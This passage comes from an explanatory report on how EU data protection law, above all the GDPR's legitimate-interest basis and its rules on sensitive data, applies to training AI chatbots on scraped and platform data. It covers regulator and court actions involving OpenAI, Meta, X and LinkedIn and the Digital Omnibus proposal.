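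An output filter may stop a chatbot from telling a stranger about the woman's job loss, but the company has still copied her post and may still hold it, and the model may still contain it. A filter also doesn't reduce the loss of control over one's data or the sense of surveillance, which the EDPB counts among the effects of scraping. The American privacy group EPIC has urged the Board to go further than its draft, arguing that there is "nothing innovative" in violating privacy for profit.

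It would be reasonable to give a filter some weight, because disclosure to strangers is often the most serious harm, but less than leaving the post out or removing the names before training, since those steps protect people even when a filter fails.

Wery also argues that a regulator should not unduly replace a company's assessment with its own when the company has acted reasonably. The test has no formula, so reasonable assessments can differ. If regulators defer to any reasonable assessment, a developer that documents its reasoning well may win cases in which the regulator would have weighed the interests differently.

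### If the company gets the test wrong

A company may discover that it failed the test only after training and releasing its chatbot. In that case, its processing was unlawful, and the regulator can impose measures in response. What happens to the model depends on whether it still contains personal data.

If a model trained unlawfully still contains personal data and the company that developed it also deploys it, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says regulators should decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too. If another business deploys the model, that business should first check that the developer didn't train it unlawfully. The check should cover where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement, and should be more thorough when the planned use is riskier.

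If the model is anonymous and its use involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that use, and the EDPB concludes that unlawful training should not affect it. This gives a developer a strong incentive to claim anonymity, because it could train the model unlawfully, accept the penalty and still keep the product. The Board's strict standard for anonymity limits this incentive, but also makes the outcome uncertain for any business that builds on someone else's model.

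### Objecting before and after training

People who object under Article 21 GDPR must give reasons relating to their particular situation. A woman might explain, for example, that a violent former partner could use one of her online posts to find her. The company training the model must then stop processing her data unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims.

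The company faces a harder test once a person objects to the use of their data. It originally weighed its interest against those of everyone on the forums at once, but now it must justify using one person's data, knowing that person's reasons for objecting. For this it needs compelling grounds, which an ordinary legitimate interest does not provide. Such grounds are hard to imagine for keeping a single post in a training set, since a chatbot hardly depends on it.

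The right to object under Article 21 works less well in practice. The woman has to learn about the scraping, find the company and persuade it that her situation is special. Ideally she does this before training, because afterwards the company can easily remove her post from the dataset but not from the model.

An unconditional right to object goes further, because people can refuse without giving reasons and before the company processes their data. The EDPB also suggests waiting for a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and training on it, to give people time to refuse. For an online service, the CNIL recommends a simple checkbox that is easy to find, and says that refusing must not affect people's use of the service.

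Companies that scrape websites have no checkbox to offer people, but they could keep an opt-out list. Under the EDPB's proposal, people would tell the company how to identify them on particular sites, if possible before it collects anything. A forum user could give a nickname and the forum's address. Someone else could give a name, but a common name would match many other people, and the company would have to store the name to exclude it. The list would also miss posts that describe someone without using the details they supplied.

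A company that does not need to identify the people in its dataset does not have to gather more information about them just to answer requests for access or erasure, so people making these requests may have to supply the information needed to find their data. The CNIL recommends keeping the source address of each item where this creates no further risk. People could then find pages about themselves with an ordinary search engine and send the addresses to the company.

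The unconditional right is voluntary. Offering it does not guarantee that a company will pass the balancing test, and a company can pass without it if its other safeguards are good enough.

### Sensitive data and the search-engine ruling

Passing the three-part test does not lift the separate ban on processing special category data. The exception for information that people have manifestly made public may cover a person's public posts about their own depression, but not their posts about a friend's multiple sclerosis.

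A company often cannot tell which posts contain sensitive data until it has scraped them, and scraping already counts as processing. The EDPB expects some sensitive data to remain in training sets despite every precaution. If EU law offers no justification for processing this data, scraping it is unlawful, however careful the company has been.

In the draft, the EDPB looks for a solution in GC and Others (C-136/17), a 2019 Court of Justice ruling on search engines. The Court held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to search engines, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", because of the specific nature of their work. The ban covers the links shown in a search for a person's name, which the operator has to check when that person makes a request. The operator does not have to examine every page on the web beforehand.

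The EDPB considers that this reasoning can apply to training if four conditions hold:

- The processing has relevant similarities to that of a search engine.
- The sensitive data is incidental and residual, meaning that the company did not intend to collect it and some got through despite measures to prevent this.
- It is difficult or impossible to tell whether, and to what extent, the scraping includes sensitive data, and so to prevent its collection.
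- The company takes measures, within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, to prevent the sensitive data from spreading.

The cycling forum could meet the second condition, because any health data on it is there by chance. A support forum for people with multiple sclerosis could not, because anyone who decides to scrape it knows it contains health data. The company would have to find another exception for that forum or leave it out.

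The measures require the company to filter data before collecting it and to delete sensitive data from the dataset as soon as it finds any. If someone requests deletion, a plausible indication that the data is sensitive is enough. During development, the company must add output filters and test whether attackers can extract sensitive data. Once the chatbot is in use, the company must keep monitoring its answers and react immediately when sensitive data appears. It must also verify regularly that these measures work.

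### Whether a chatbot is enough like a search engine

The comparison has some basis, because search engines and AI developers both copy enormous numbers of pages that other people wrote and cannot read them all first. Applying the ban strictly to every page would have made general search engines practically impossible in the EU, and would do the same to broad scraping for AI. However, the Board does not explain which similarities are "relevant". It leaves each company to show that its training resembles a search engine's work, although the whole argument depends on that resemblance.

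Search engines and chatbots differ mainly in what happens after a complaint. A search engine can remove the link, and the person can see that it has gone. A chatbot's developer can delete the post from its dataset and block certain answers, but the filter may miss a rephrased question, and the information may remain in the model. In the ruling, the search operator did not have to check in advance, but its duty to act on requests made up for this. A developer training a model has similar freedom but can offer only a much weaker remedy.

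A search engine also sends people to a source they can read and judge for themselves, whereas a chatbot may repeat a claim about someone's health without giving its source, or combine it with other information.

The EDPB partly compensates for this by asking more of AI developers in advance than the Court asked of search engines. GC and Others did not require a search engine to filter out sensitive pages before indexing them, but the draft requires a developer to try. This may protect a friend better than a right to complain later if the filters detect the friend's illness, but it doesn't help if they miss it and the friend never learns about the training.

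The third condition could perversely favour companies that know less about their data, because they can more easily argue that they were unable to prevent the collection of sensitive data. The EDPB admits that developers may struggle to determine what personal data a scraped dataset contains, and that it is "not obvious" how they can then demonstrate compliance, but they must still do so. The requirement to define precise criteria should prevent companies from benefiting from deliberate ignorance, if regulators enforce it.

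A developer's ignorance of what its training data contains is also partly a choice. An audit of a small random sample revealed a great deal about the CommonPool image set. A developer could likewise sample its forum posts, estimate how much health data they contain and adjust its filters before training. Sampling would not find every sensitive post, but it would show whether few remained. A regulator could reasonably demand at least this check before accepting that the sensitive data was incidental.

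Industry groups want regulators to treat legitimate interest as a normal basis for training. *Legitimate interest* (2024), by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, describes it as one of six equally valid bases and a key one for new technologies. In its response to the first draft of the guidelines, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2024), a think tank at a law firm, asked the EDPB to recognise it for AI training and to add positive examples. The EDPB agrees that the bases rank equally, but warns that a proper assessment is "not a straightforward exercise".

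The industry's strongest argument is that nobody can obtain consent from everyone on the web. That is true, but it is not enough for scraping to pass the test, because a company could still license text, scrape fewer sites or leave out personal stories. The argument is more persuasive for sensitive data, because even a careful company will collect some by accident from ordinary forums.

Better unlearning methods would make the comparison with search engines more convincing. The EDPB's draft treats unlearning as a possible alternative to output filters and retraining, if the methods can one day guarantee that specific data is gone. If the friend with multiple sclerosis knew to ask, a developer could then remove the friend's data from the model, roughly as a search engine removes a link.

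## How regulators and courts have judged companies' training plans

Since 2023, European authorities have intervened in the training plans of OpenAI, Meta, X and LinkedIn. Each company made changes in response, such as adding a way to object or excluding some data. But hardly any authority or court has fully examined whether the training was lawful and published its reasons.

Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the data protection authority of the country where a company has its main or only EU office leads any case that affects people in several member states. For many of the largest technology companies, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). If a company has no EU office, each national authority can act against it separately.

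### OpenAI and the annulled fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first, and its investigation began with news reports of a technical fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Ten days after the fault, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April and ordered OpenAI to make several changes. Within weeks, OpenAI published a privacy notice, gave people a way to opt out of training and introduced age checks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

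The Garante then fined OpenAI €15 million, in a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced that December. Its main finding on training was that OpenAI had not shown that it identified any legal basis before it began processing personal data to train the models behind ChatGPT. This leaves open whether legitimate interest could have covered the training if OpenAI had done the assessment in time. The Garante also found that OpenAI had informed people poorly, had not checked users' ages, had not reported the March 2023 data breach to the regulator and had not run an information campaign it had been ordered to run. It ordered the company to run a new six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and on the internet.

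OpenAI challenged the decision in court. In March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. The Garante had opened its formal case against OpenAI in January 2024. About three weeks later, the DPC recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment, which made Ireland the lead authority. The court held that the Garante should have handed over the case then. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been made.

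The Garante had argued that this rule applies only to ongoing breaches, and that it had fined OpenAI for breaches that were over. It had sent the rest of the file to Ireland. The court rejected the distinction between ongoing and past breaches, partly because a judge would have to examine the merits of a case to decide which authority could examine it. The court did not consider OpenAI's other arguments, so, as PPC Land reported, it never determined whether the training had a valid legal basis.

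Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, argue that the ruling may leave no authority able to act. A lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, and they doubt that this power covers conduct that ended before the establishment existed. They apply the same reasoning to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment and which a dozen European authorities are investigating. If DeepSeek had an EU office recognised a month before one of them issued a fine, the fine and every other pending case would fail.

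The court's wish for a clear rule is reasonable, since lawyers could argue at length about whether a finished training run is a past act or a continuing one. But a court that removes one authority should also establish that another can take over, and according to Christakis and Monga, this court never did. They suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question. When the judgment was announced, the Garante said it had to see the reasons before deciding whether to appeal.

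The Cross-Border Data Forum describes the fine as Europe's only final enforcement decision about the period when generative AI reached the public. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023, but none had published a final decision on that period by March 2026. The fine no longer applies, but the changes OpenAI made during the temporary ban are still in place.

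### Meta's pause and restart

In March 2024, Meta told the DPC, its lead authority, that it wanted to train a language model on data from its adult users in the EU. On 10 June it announced a start date of 26 June. It relied on legitimate interest and offered an objection form, but Pesch (2025), in *AI hot mess*, writes that Meta had hidden the form so deep in its apps that news outlets published guides to finding it.

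A few days earlier, noyb had filed complaints in 11 countries. The group read Meta's new privacy policy as covering non-public data too, and Meta then stated that it would use only public content. The DPC also raised concerns, and Meta postponed the training. The law firm Freshfields (2025) calls the postponement a voluntary decision after feedback from regulators, while Cross-Border Data Forum credits the DPC with securing it. Both accounts may be accurate. The DPC did not need to issue an order, which would have had to set out which parts of the plan broke the law.

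During the pause, the DPC asked the EDPB for a common European position, and the Board responded with Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. Meta then submitted a revised plan, and the DPC collected comments from other authorities and made further recommendations. In response, Meta improved its notices and objection form, removed some identifying details from the training data and added filters to the model's output. The DPC did not prohibit the training, which began on 27 May 2025, but required Meta to report in October on how well these safeguards worked.

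noyb still considered the plan unlawful. On 14 May 2025 it announced a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop that often precedes a lawsuit, and gave Meta a week to respond. Its founder, Max Schrems, made two arguments. One, reported in The Star's *Advocacy group threatens Meta with injunction over use of EU data* (2025), was that the Court of Justice had already refused to let Meta rely on legitimate interest for targeted advertising, so the company could hardly rely on it to collect everything for AI. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because advertising profiles single out individuals and a training set normally does not.

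Schrems also disputed that the processing was necessary, challenging the assumption that a large training set requires everybody's data. Meta has about 400 million users in Europe, and he said that consent from 10% of them would be enough to learn European languages and idioms, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta served with 'cease and desist' notice for using Europeans' data*. Nobody has shown that 10% would agree, or that their posts would cover the smaller languages well.

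noyb warned that an injunction could force Meta to delete any model it had trained unlawfully, including the whole model if European data was mixed in with other data. Schrems also mentioned a class action for damages of perhaps €500 per user, which for 400 million users would be €200 billion. noyb has not gone to court over this yet. Its register of collective actions, which includes a case filed in June 2026, lists the injunction against Meta as "planned".

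### The Cologne ruling

Another organisation, the consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia (Verbraucherzentrale NRW), did sue. On 12 May 2025 it asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction to stop the training before it started. The court heard the case on 22 May and refused the injunction the next day.

The judgment, which the Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published, is the most detailed European ruling on the use of platform posts for training. But the association challenged only the use of adults' public posts and other public content, so the court did not rule on people's exchanges with Meta's chatbot. The court also made only the quick assessment that urgent cases require, in which Meta had to show that its facts were more likely true than not.

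#### Why the court found the posts necessary

Meta said it wanted to offer an assistant adapted to regional customs that could answer questions, plan holidays and draft texts. The court accepted this as a legitimate interest. The association argued that Meta could use anonymised or synthetic data, or train only on exchanges with its chatbot, and that it had to justify every item in the dataset.

The court disagreed. According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), it accepted Meta's account that the company had examined synthetic data and found it less suitable. It considered scraping the open web a worse alternative, since people would lose the safeguards Meta had built for its own users and the data would be less regional. The court also reasoned that nobody could meet a requirement to justify every item, and that imposing one would make the EDPB's acceptance that legitimate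 interest can cover training meaningless.

The court treated necessity mainly as a question about kinds of data and gave Meta credit for removing direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who took part in the hearing, largely agreed with the court on necessity but had doubts about especially intrusive details such as number plates and credit card numbers.

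#### What users could expect

The court was stricter with Meta on users' expectations. It found that users could reasonably expect their posts to become training data only from 26 June 2024, the start date Meta had originally announced. Before then, most people did not know that AI systems needed training on huge amounts of text. Meta had pointed out that other AI companies scraped the web, but the court held that a possibly abusive industry practice cannot determine what people may expect. Meta's own terms also protected accounts against scraping. The court also did not think that people who expect a platform to improve its products should therefore expect it to build a separate AI model that anyone can use.

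The choice of date is debatable. Meta withdrew its announcement soon after making it, so a user who followed the news in the summer of 2024 might have concluded that the training had been cancelled. The Hamburg commissioner would have preferred 27 May 2025, when training began. The EDPB considers a clause in a privacy policy insufficient. Meta's announcement was more visible than that, but it came from the company that benefits from the expectation.

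Yet the court let Meta use the older posts as well, and its reasons varied with the data:

| Data | How the person could keep it out | The court's main reason for allowing its use |
|---|---|---|
| A user's own posts since 26 June 2024 | Object, or make the posts private | The user could expect the training |
| A user's own older posts | Object, or make the posts private | The user had an effective way to refuse |
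| Information about someone in another person's post | None, unless the account holder acted | The intrusion was fairly small, given Meta's safeguards |

For older posts, the court relied heavily on the right to object in its balancing test. It considered the objection form simple and about six weeks enough time to decide. It recognised that ordinary users could hardly judge how an AI system works, but replied that anyone in doubt was free to object. This effectively leaves users to resolve the uncertainty, and if they ignore the notice, their posts can be used for training.

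The court acknowledged that people mentioned in other people's posts did not have that choice, and that nobody could object to the use of posts from the accounts of institutions such as schools, nurseries and companies. It also accepted that children's photos could enter the dataset through adults' accounts. But it reasoned that the information was already public and searchable, and that a detail appearing only once in a huge dataset would probably not reappear in a model's answers. Research on memorisation mostly supports this last point for private individuals.

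The court's answer to the problem of deletion is less convincing. Meta promised at the hearing that it would leave a person's data out of future training if necessary, and the court expected the information to "fade". That may happen in Meta's own chatbot as newer models replace older ones. But Meta has published many of its models for anyone to download, and the information will not fade from old copies on other people's computers.

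#### Sensitive data

The court was certain that the dataset would include special category data and that removing all identifying details was impractical. It applied the exception for data that people have manifestly made public to what users had posted publicly about themselves. The exception could not cover what they had posted about others, because users cannot give up another person's protection.

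Under the Bundeskartellamt ruling, a single sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under the ban on processing sensitive data, even if the company was not looking for it. This should have been a serious problem for Meta. The Cologne court avoided this result by relying on GC and Others, the ruling on search engines. It held that if a company does not seek out sensitive data, the ban takes effect only once the person concerned asks for its removal. The court considered the Bundeskartellamt case too different because it concerned personalised advertising.

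The court supported this reading with the EU's AI Act. Lawmakers wanted Europe to lead in trustworthy AI and knew that training large models requires vast amounts of data. The court reasoned that they would have created an exception if they had thought the GDPR made such training impossible. But lawmakers may leave a conflict unresolved because they disagree about it, and the AI Act states that it leaves the GDPR unaffected. The court acknowledged that a full trial might have to refer the question to the Court of Justice.

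The Cologne court required less of Meta than the EDPB's draft on scraping would, because the draft also requires filtering before anyone complains. If a Facebook user mentions a friend's multiple sclerosis in a public post, the friend may never find out and so never complain. Under the court's reading, the ban on processing sensitive data would then never take effect.

#### The Digital Markets Act

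The association also argued that Meta was breaking the Digital Markets Act, which prohibits gatekeepers from combining personal data from different core services without consent. Meta planned to put posts from Facebook and Instagram into one training set. The court decided that "combining" means deliberately linking data about the same person, as in a user profile, and that putting partly de-identified fragments into a shared "data silo" does not count.

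The Cologne court admitted that some German scholars disagree, and that one of the law's aims is to stop gatekeepers from profiting from their pooled data. But it thought lawmakers were concerned with profiles and did not have AI training in mind. The Commission and the EDPB take the opposite view in their draft guidelines of October 2025. If they keep that view in the final version, other courts will have good reason not to follow Cologne on this point.

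### Criticism of the ruling

Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable", as heise online's *Cologne ruling* reported. Pesch, a law professor, offers the most detailed criticism. She reports that the judges said at the hearing that the plan would clearly violate the Digital Markets Act and suggested that Meta delay training for two or three months, but decided the opposite overnight. Her account relies on two people who attended, one of whom was involved on the association's side, and on three pages of minutes covering six hours. Judges may change their minds after a hearing, so the reversal alone does not show that they were wrong.

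Pesch's objections to the evidence are stronger. The night before the hearing, the DPC published a one-page press release about Meta's plan that cited no provision of the GDPR. According to her sources, the court still said it would probably have to follow the DPC's assessment. In its judgment, the court also treated a Meta product manager's statements as formal declarations, which are a crime to falsify in Germany, but her sources say the statements did not meet the formal requirements.

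She adds that the judgment never mentions Llama, the family of general-purpose models that Meta was training, or what people would use it for. The court needed to know this for its balancing test, because someone may be able to extract far more personal data from a model they can download than from a feature that transcribes voice messages.

Pesch objects that the GDPR contains no legitimate interest exception for sensitive data. The urgent ruling is nevertheless final, as the law firm Loschelder (2025) notes. The association could still bring a full case, but the training took place long ago.

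### Later attempts to stop Meta

Shortly before training began, the Hamburg commissioner started an urgent procedure against Meta. He wanted to ban the use of German users' data for at least three months, Taylor Wessing reported. After the Cologne judgment he dropped the plan, citing the need for a consistent European position.

On 27 June 2025 a Dutch foundation, SOMI, asked the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein to halt Meta's training, which was already under way. In August the court rejected the application as not urgent, because SOMI had known of Meta's plans since the 14 April announcement. Pesch finds it odd that a court would reject a case about a current violation because the claimant could have sued before it began. In practice, anyone who wanted a court to intervene quickly had only a few weeks to apply, when, as Pesch points out, important details of the plan were still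 unclear.

noyb's complaints from June 2024 went to the authorities instead of the courts. noyb's log for one of them records that the DPC circulated a preliminary draft in spring 2025 and made its decision on 16 March 2026. noyb marks the case as "lost".

In these cases, each institution relied on another. The Cologne court saw no reason to depart from the safeguards that the European authorities had developed with Meta, and noted that the DPC had not prohibited the training. The Hamburg commissioner then deferred to the court. The DPC had examined the plan for the longest, but when training was about to start, it published only a press release without legal reasoning.

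### X and LinkedIn

X, formerly Twitter, used European users' public posts by default to train Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI, without waiting for its regulator's view. Users could refuse through a setting, but according to Pesch most learned about the training from another user's viral post. In August 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop the training. Cross-Border Data Forum describes this as the first time a lead authority had used such powers against AI training.

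X agreed to permanently stop the processing, and the case ended in September 2024 without a ruling on whether the training had been lawful. In April 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a formal inquiry into that question. Unlike the settlement, the inquiry can lead to a reasoned decision and a fine.

LinkedIn proceeded more like Meta. It told the DPC in March 2025 that it planned to train generative models on European members' data, and it narrowed the plan before training began that November. It relied on legitimate interest and used profile details and public posts but not private messages. Members could opt out through an account setting that allowed training by default.

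X's case shows how much the DPC's usual approach depends on timing. Meta and LinkedIn came to the DPC before they trained on Europeans' posts, so it could change their plans. X had already used Europeans' posts by the time the DPC took it to court.

### The DPC's account of its own work

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, a report the Data Protection Commission (DPC) published in September 2026, describes the DPC's supervision of AI products from 2021 to 2025 as a "quasi-regulatory sandbox" separate from formal inquiries. Companies voluntarily present a product before launch, and DPC staff identify risks and recommend changes. The number of these contacts about AI rose significantly over the five years, partly because of generative AI.

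Most of the Data Protection Commission's reviews of companies' training plans ended with recommendations. In its summary of the *DPC AI Insights Report*, the Commission credits these reviews with significant improvements in companies' legal bases, their notices to users, the amount of data they use and the protection of children. It singles out legitimate interest for AI training as a critical area. It stresses that it is ready to intervene urgently if a company does not reduce the risks enough, and it presents the report as guidance for other companies.

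The DPC is assessing its own performance in the report, and a count of recommendations does not show how many of them companies followed or how well the changes protect people. But the report gives other developers a better idea of what the DPC looks for than short press statements could.

### Private messages and AI agents

The latest example of this approach concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user and may have access to the user's email and messages. Several companies had planned to train on data that their agents or similar tools obtained from private messages. On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission announced in *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that these companies had committed not to do so.

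The DPC took an unusually firm position on training on private communications, calling it a serious intrusion for users and non-users alike and stating that it does not comply with the GDPR. It paid particular attention to people who write to someone who has a software agent and don't know that the agent will read their message. It also obtained commitments from several companies not to train on special category data, although its talks on this and other issues continue.

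For the friend with multiple sclerosis, this may be the most useful intervention so far. If the friend emails the man about the diagnosis and his agent reads the message, the companies that made the commitment will not train on it. The friend does not need to know about the agent, find a form or give reasons, and no opt-out available to the man's correspondents could have achieved that.

However, the DPC did not name the companies, so a European Gemini user who has connected Gmail cannot tell whether Google is one of them. The statement also does not specify which GDPR provision the training would have breached. It is therefore unclear how the DPC would treat a friend's message that a user copies into a chatbot by hand, although the friend has as little say in that as in what an agent reads.

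### Negotiation in place of decisions

The DPC argues that early contact with companies is the most effective route to responsible innovation. This argument is especially strong for training, because developers cannot reliably remove data from a finished model. A fine three years later may deter other companies, but it does not help the people whose posts are already in the model. Meta's pause kept data out for almost a year, and companies that gave up training on private messages may have kept that data out permanently.

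Fines have also been vulnerable to court challenges. In the same month that the Rome court annulled OpenAI's fine, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon over targeted advertising. The Luxembourg court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. Measured only by what changed for users, negotiation has achieved more than fines.

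Critics worry mainly about what happens outside the negotiated case. Cross-Border Data Forum credits the DPC for its results with Meta and X, but distinguishes between improving one company's practices and setting a precedent that clarifies the rules for everyone. Pesch considers the DPC notoriously friendly to the companies it supervises, and thinks regulators should demand solid evidence about privacy risks before they allow training, instead of watching the consequences afterwards.

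The terms that Meta received give her view some support. After a year of talks, people still could not object to the use of information about them in other users' posts. The DPC may have had good reasons to accept this. But without a published balancing test, nobody can check whether it weighed the interests of people without accounts, who were not represented in the negotiations, or decided the problem was too hard to solve.

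Even flawed court judgments are easier to challenge than the outcomes of the DPC's negotiations, because courts have to give reasons. Christakis and Monga could therefore dispute the Rome court's reasoning, and Pesch the Cologne court's. The DPC could keep the advantages of early negotiation and still answer much of this criticism if, once a product launches, it published the company's balancing test and its own reasons for accepting it, leaving out real trade secrets. It would also have to name the companies that made commitments, since users are unlikely to notice a broken commitment if they don't know which company made it.

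## The EU proposal to write AI into the GDPR

The EDPB, the DPC and the Cologne court have all accepted that legitimate interest can cover AI training, but the GDPR itself does not mention AI. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed to change that in the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, the cookie rules and several other digital laws with the stated aim of simplifying them. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI.

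The change is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, must each adopt a position and then negotiate a final text with the Commission. The Council adopted its position on 21 October 2026 and renumbered the article as 88bis. Parliament expects to adopt its own in February 2027.

### Three versions of the rule

The versions differ most on the right to object and on special category data:

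| | Present law | Commission's Article 88c | Council's Article 88bis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing test | Required | Required | Required |
| Right to object | People must give reasons, and the company can refuse on compelling grounds | Unconditional | The same right as in present law |
| Special category data | Banned unless an exception applies, and none is specific to AI | New exception for AI; the company must remove what it finds, or shield it if removal takes disproportionate effort | New exception for incidental leftovers only; the company must delete what it finds, or shield it if deletion is technically impossible |
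| Other laws that require consent | Apply alongside the GDPR | Expressly preserved | Apply alongside the GDPR |

The Commission's proposed Article 88c, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), covers processing that is "necessary for the interests of the controller" in developing or operating AI. Such processing "may be pursued for legitimate interests", where appropriate, unless the data subject's interests or rights override them. A company would therefore still have to show that it needs the data and weigh its interest against the data subject's. The article would mainly help companies show that their interest is legitimate, which is the first part of the test and one that few chatbot developers fail today.

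Under the Commission's recitals, the balancing favours AI that benefits the public, for example by improving access to services, and companies that respect technical signals against AI training. The recitals also tie people's reasonable expectations to their relationship with the company, which would count against a developer who scraped the 2009 cycling forum.

The Council's article also refers to Article 6(1)(f), so the balancing test stays, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*.

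#### The right to object

The Commission's draft is clearly better for data subjects than present law on one point, because it would give them an unconditional right to object. Article 88c would have required every company that relied on it to offer this right, which Meta offered voluntarily in Europe.

The Council replaced this with a reference to the existing right in Article 21. According to Cornelißen, its text applies that right to all AI processing, whatever the legal basis. This could be a small gain, because the right now mainly covers processing based on legitimate interest or a public task. But if Article 88bis merely refers to Article 21, a company could argue that the old limits still apply.

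Neither version would help people who never learn about the training, although the Commission's would have required "enhanced transparency".

#### Special category data

The proposals would change the law most for special category data. Developers who scrape the web currently have to rely on a comparison with search engines, which the Cologne court accepted and the EDPB has adopted in draft. The Omnibus would replace this comparison with a written exception in Article 9.

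In the Commission's version, a company must take measures to avoid collecting such data and remove any it finds in a dataset or model. If removal takes disproportionate effort, the company must instead keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The recitals give the example of memorised information that could be removed only by re-engineering the model. Since retraining is expensive, companies would probably use this alternative often.

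The Council narrowed the exception to incidental and residual data. According to Cornelißen, a company may shield the data instead of deleting it only if deletion is technically impossible. This protects a person whose illness appears in a friend's public post better than the Cologne ruling does, because the company must delete the information when it finds it, even if nobody has complained. But the duty to delete applies only to data the company finds, so the duty to look for it matters just as much.

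A recital in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, excludes from the new exception sensitive data "collected through prompts" while people use an AI system. If the final law keeps this wording, a provider could not use the exception to train on the man's question about his friend's multiple sclerosis.

#### Laws that require consent

Article 88c would not apply where another EU or national law, such as the Digital Markets Act, explicitly requires consent. The Council's May draft contained the same exception, but only in a recital. Cornelißen's account of the October text does not mention the exception.

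Leaving it out should make little difference, because a company with a legal basis under the GDPR must still obey other laws. Neither version of the article would settle whether gatekeepers need consent under the Digital Markets Act to pool posts in a training set.

### How the article disappeared and returned

In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026), adopted in February, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, considered Article 88c unnecessary. According to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, this was because the Board had already confirmed in 2024 that legitimate interest can sometimes be a legal basis for AI. They welcomed an exception for incidental sensitive data but asked for a clearer scope and for safeguards throughout a system's life.

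Some governments also had doubts. In its March comments in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Latvia warned that the article would undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality, the principle that the same rules apply whatever technology a company uses. In April the Council presidency, which drafts compromises for the member states, proposed deleting the article.

The presidency gave its reasons in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). It agreed with the authorities that the article added no legal certainty and shared the concern about neutrality. It also worried that singling out one legal basis would suggest a ranking among the six, when companies are supposed to choose the most suitable one for each case. It expected the unconditional right to object to be hard to apply to AI systems. Agence Europe's headline, *EU Council definitively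 closes door to use of personal data by AI*, overstated the result, since deleting the article would have left companies free to rely on legitimate interest as before.

Removing the provision could also be misread as a rejection of its substance. Commenting in *A view from Brussels* on reports that the Council might do so, Roccia argued that companies had been able to rely on legitimate interest with reasonable confidence until the Commission proposed to write it into law. If legislators deleted the proposal, companies would not know whether member states disagreed with the substance or thought the text unnecessary. The presidency's note points to the second explanation, but a company planning an expensive training run might still worry about how a court would interpret the deletion.

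The May draft offered a compromise by moving the statement about legitimate interest into a recital, as Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*. The GDPR already treats direct marketing and network security this way. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create rules, so the move would have given companies some reassurance without a special article for AI.

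Ireland took over the presidency in July, and in September a leaked Irish draft restored the article. Max Schrems of noyb warned that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game for AI corporations to use", according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) reported that critics also questioned whether Ireland, where many of these companies have their European base, could be neutral. A presidency can steer negotiations, but it needs enough other governments to agree.

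Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify their use of real data and to anonymise it. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to a rule specific to one technology, while Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark pushed for further changes to the law. The reference to Article 21 appeared only in the last drafts, after several countries had campaigned for a right to object.

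*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Council agreed its position on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. noyb says the AI clause was approved with Germany's support. Both accounts may be right, because Germany's reported objections concerned trade secrets, cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, not the AI clause. Germany had also proposed exempting some companies, non-profit organisations and individuals from the GDPR altogether.

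### A divided Parliament

The two members of the European Parliament leading work on the package disagree about its basic aim. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects compromises on data protection and doubts that weakening it would make Europe more competitive. Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wants real deregulation and believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data.

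Stroebele Romero reports that Salla would prefer European companies to use the data in Europe. Otherwise, she would include it in trade talks with the United States so that American companies at least have to pay for it. Neither version of the article provides for payment to governments or to the people the data is about.

In early October, the two were working through more than 1,500 amendments to their first draft. Parliament could restore the unconditional right to object, return the clause to a recital or delete it.

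### "Digital expropriation" or existing practice

noyb calls the Council's text "digital expropriation". It claims that processing in the context of AI would automatically be lawful, because the law would assume that a company's interest overrides everyone else's. This would include data that people entered decades ago and data about people who have never used the company's products.

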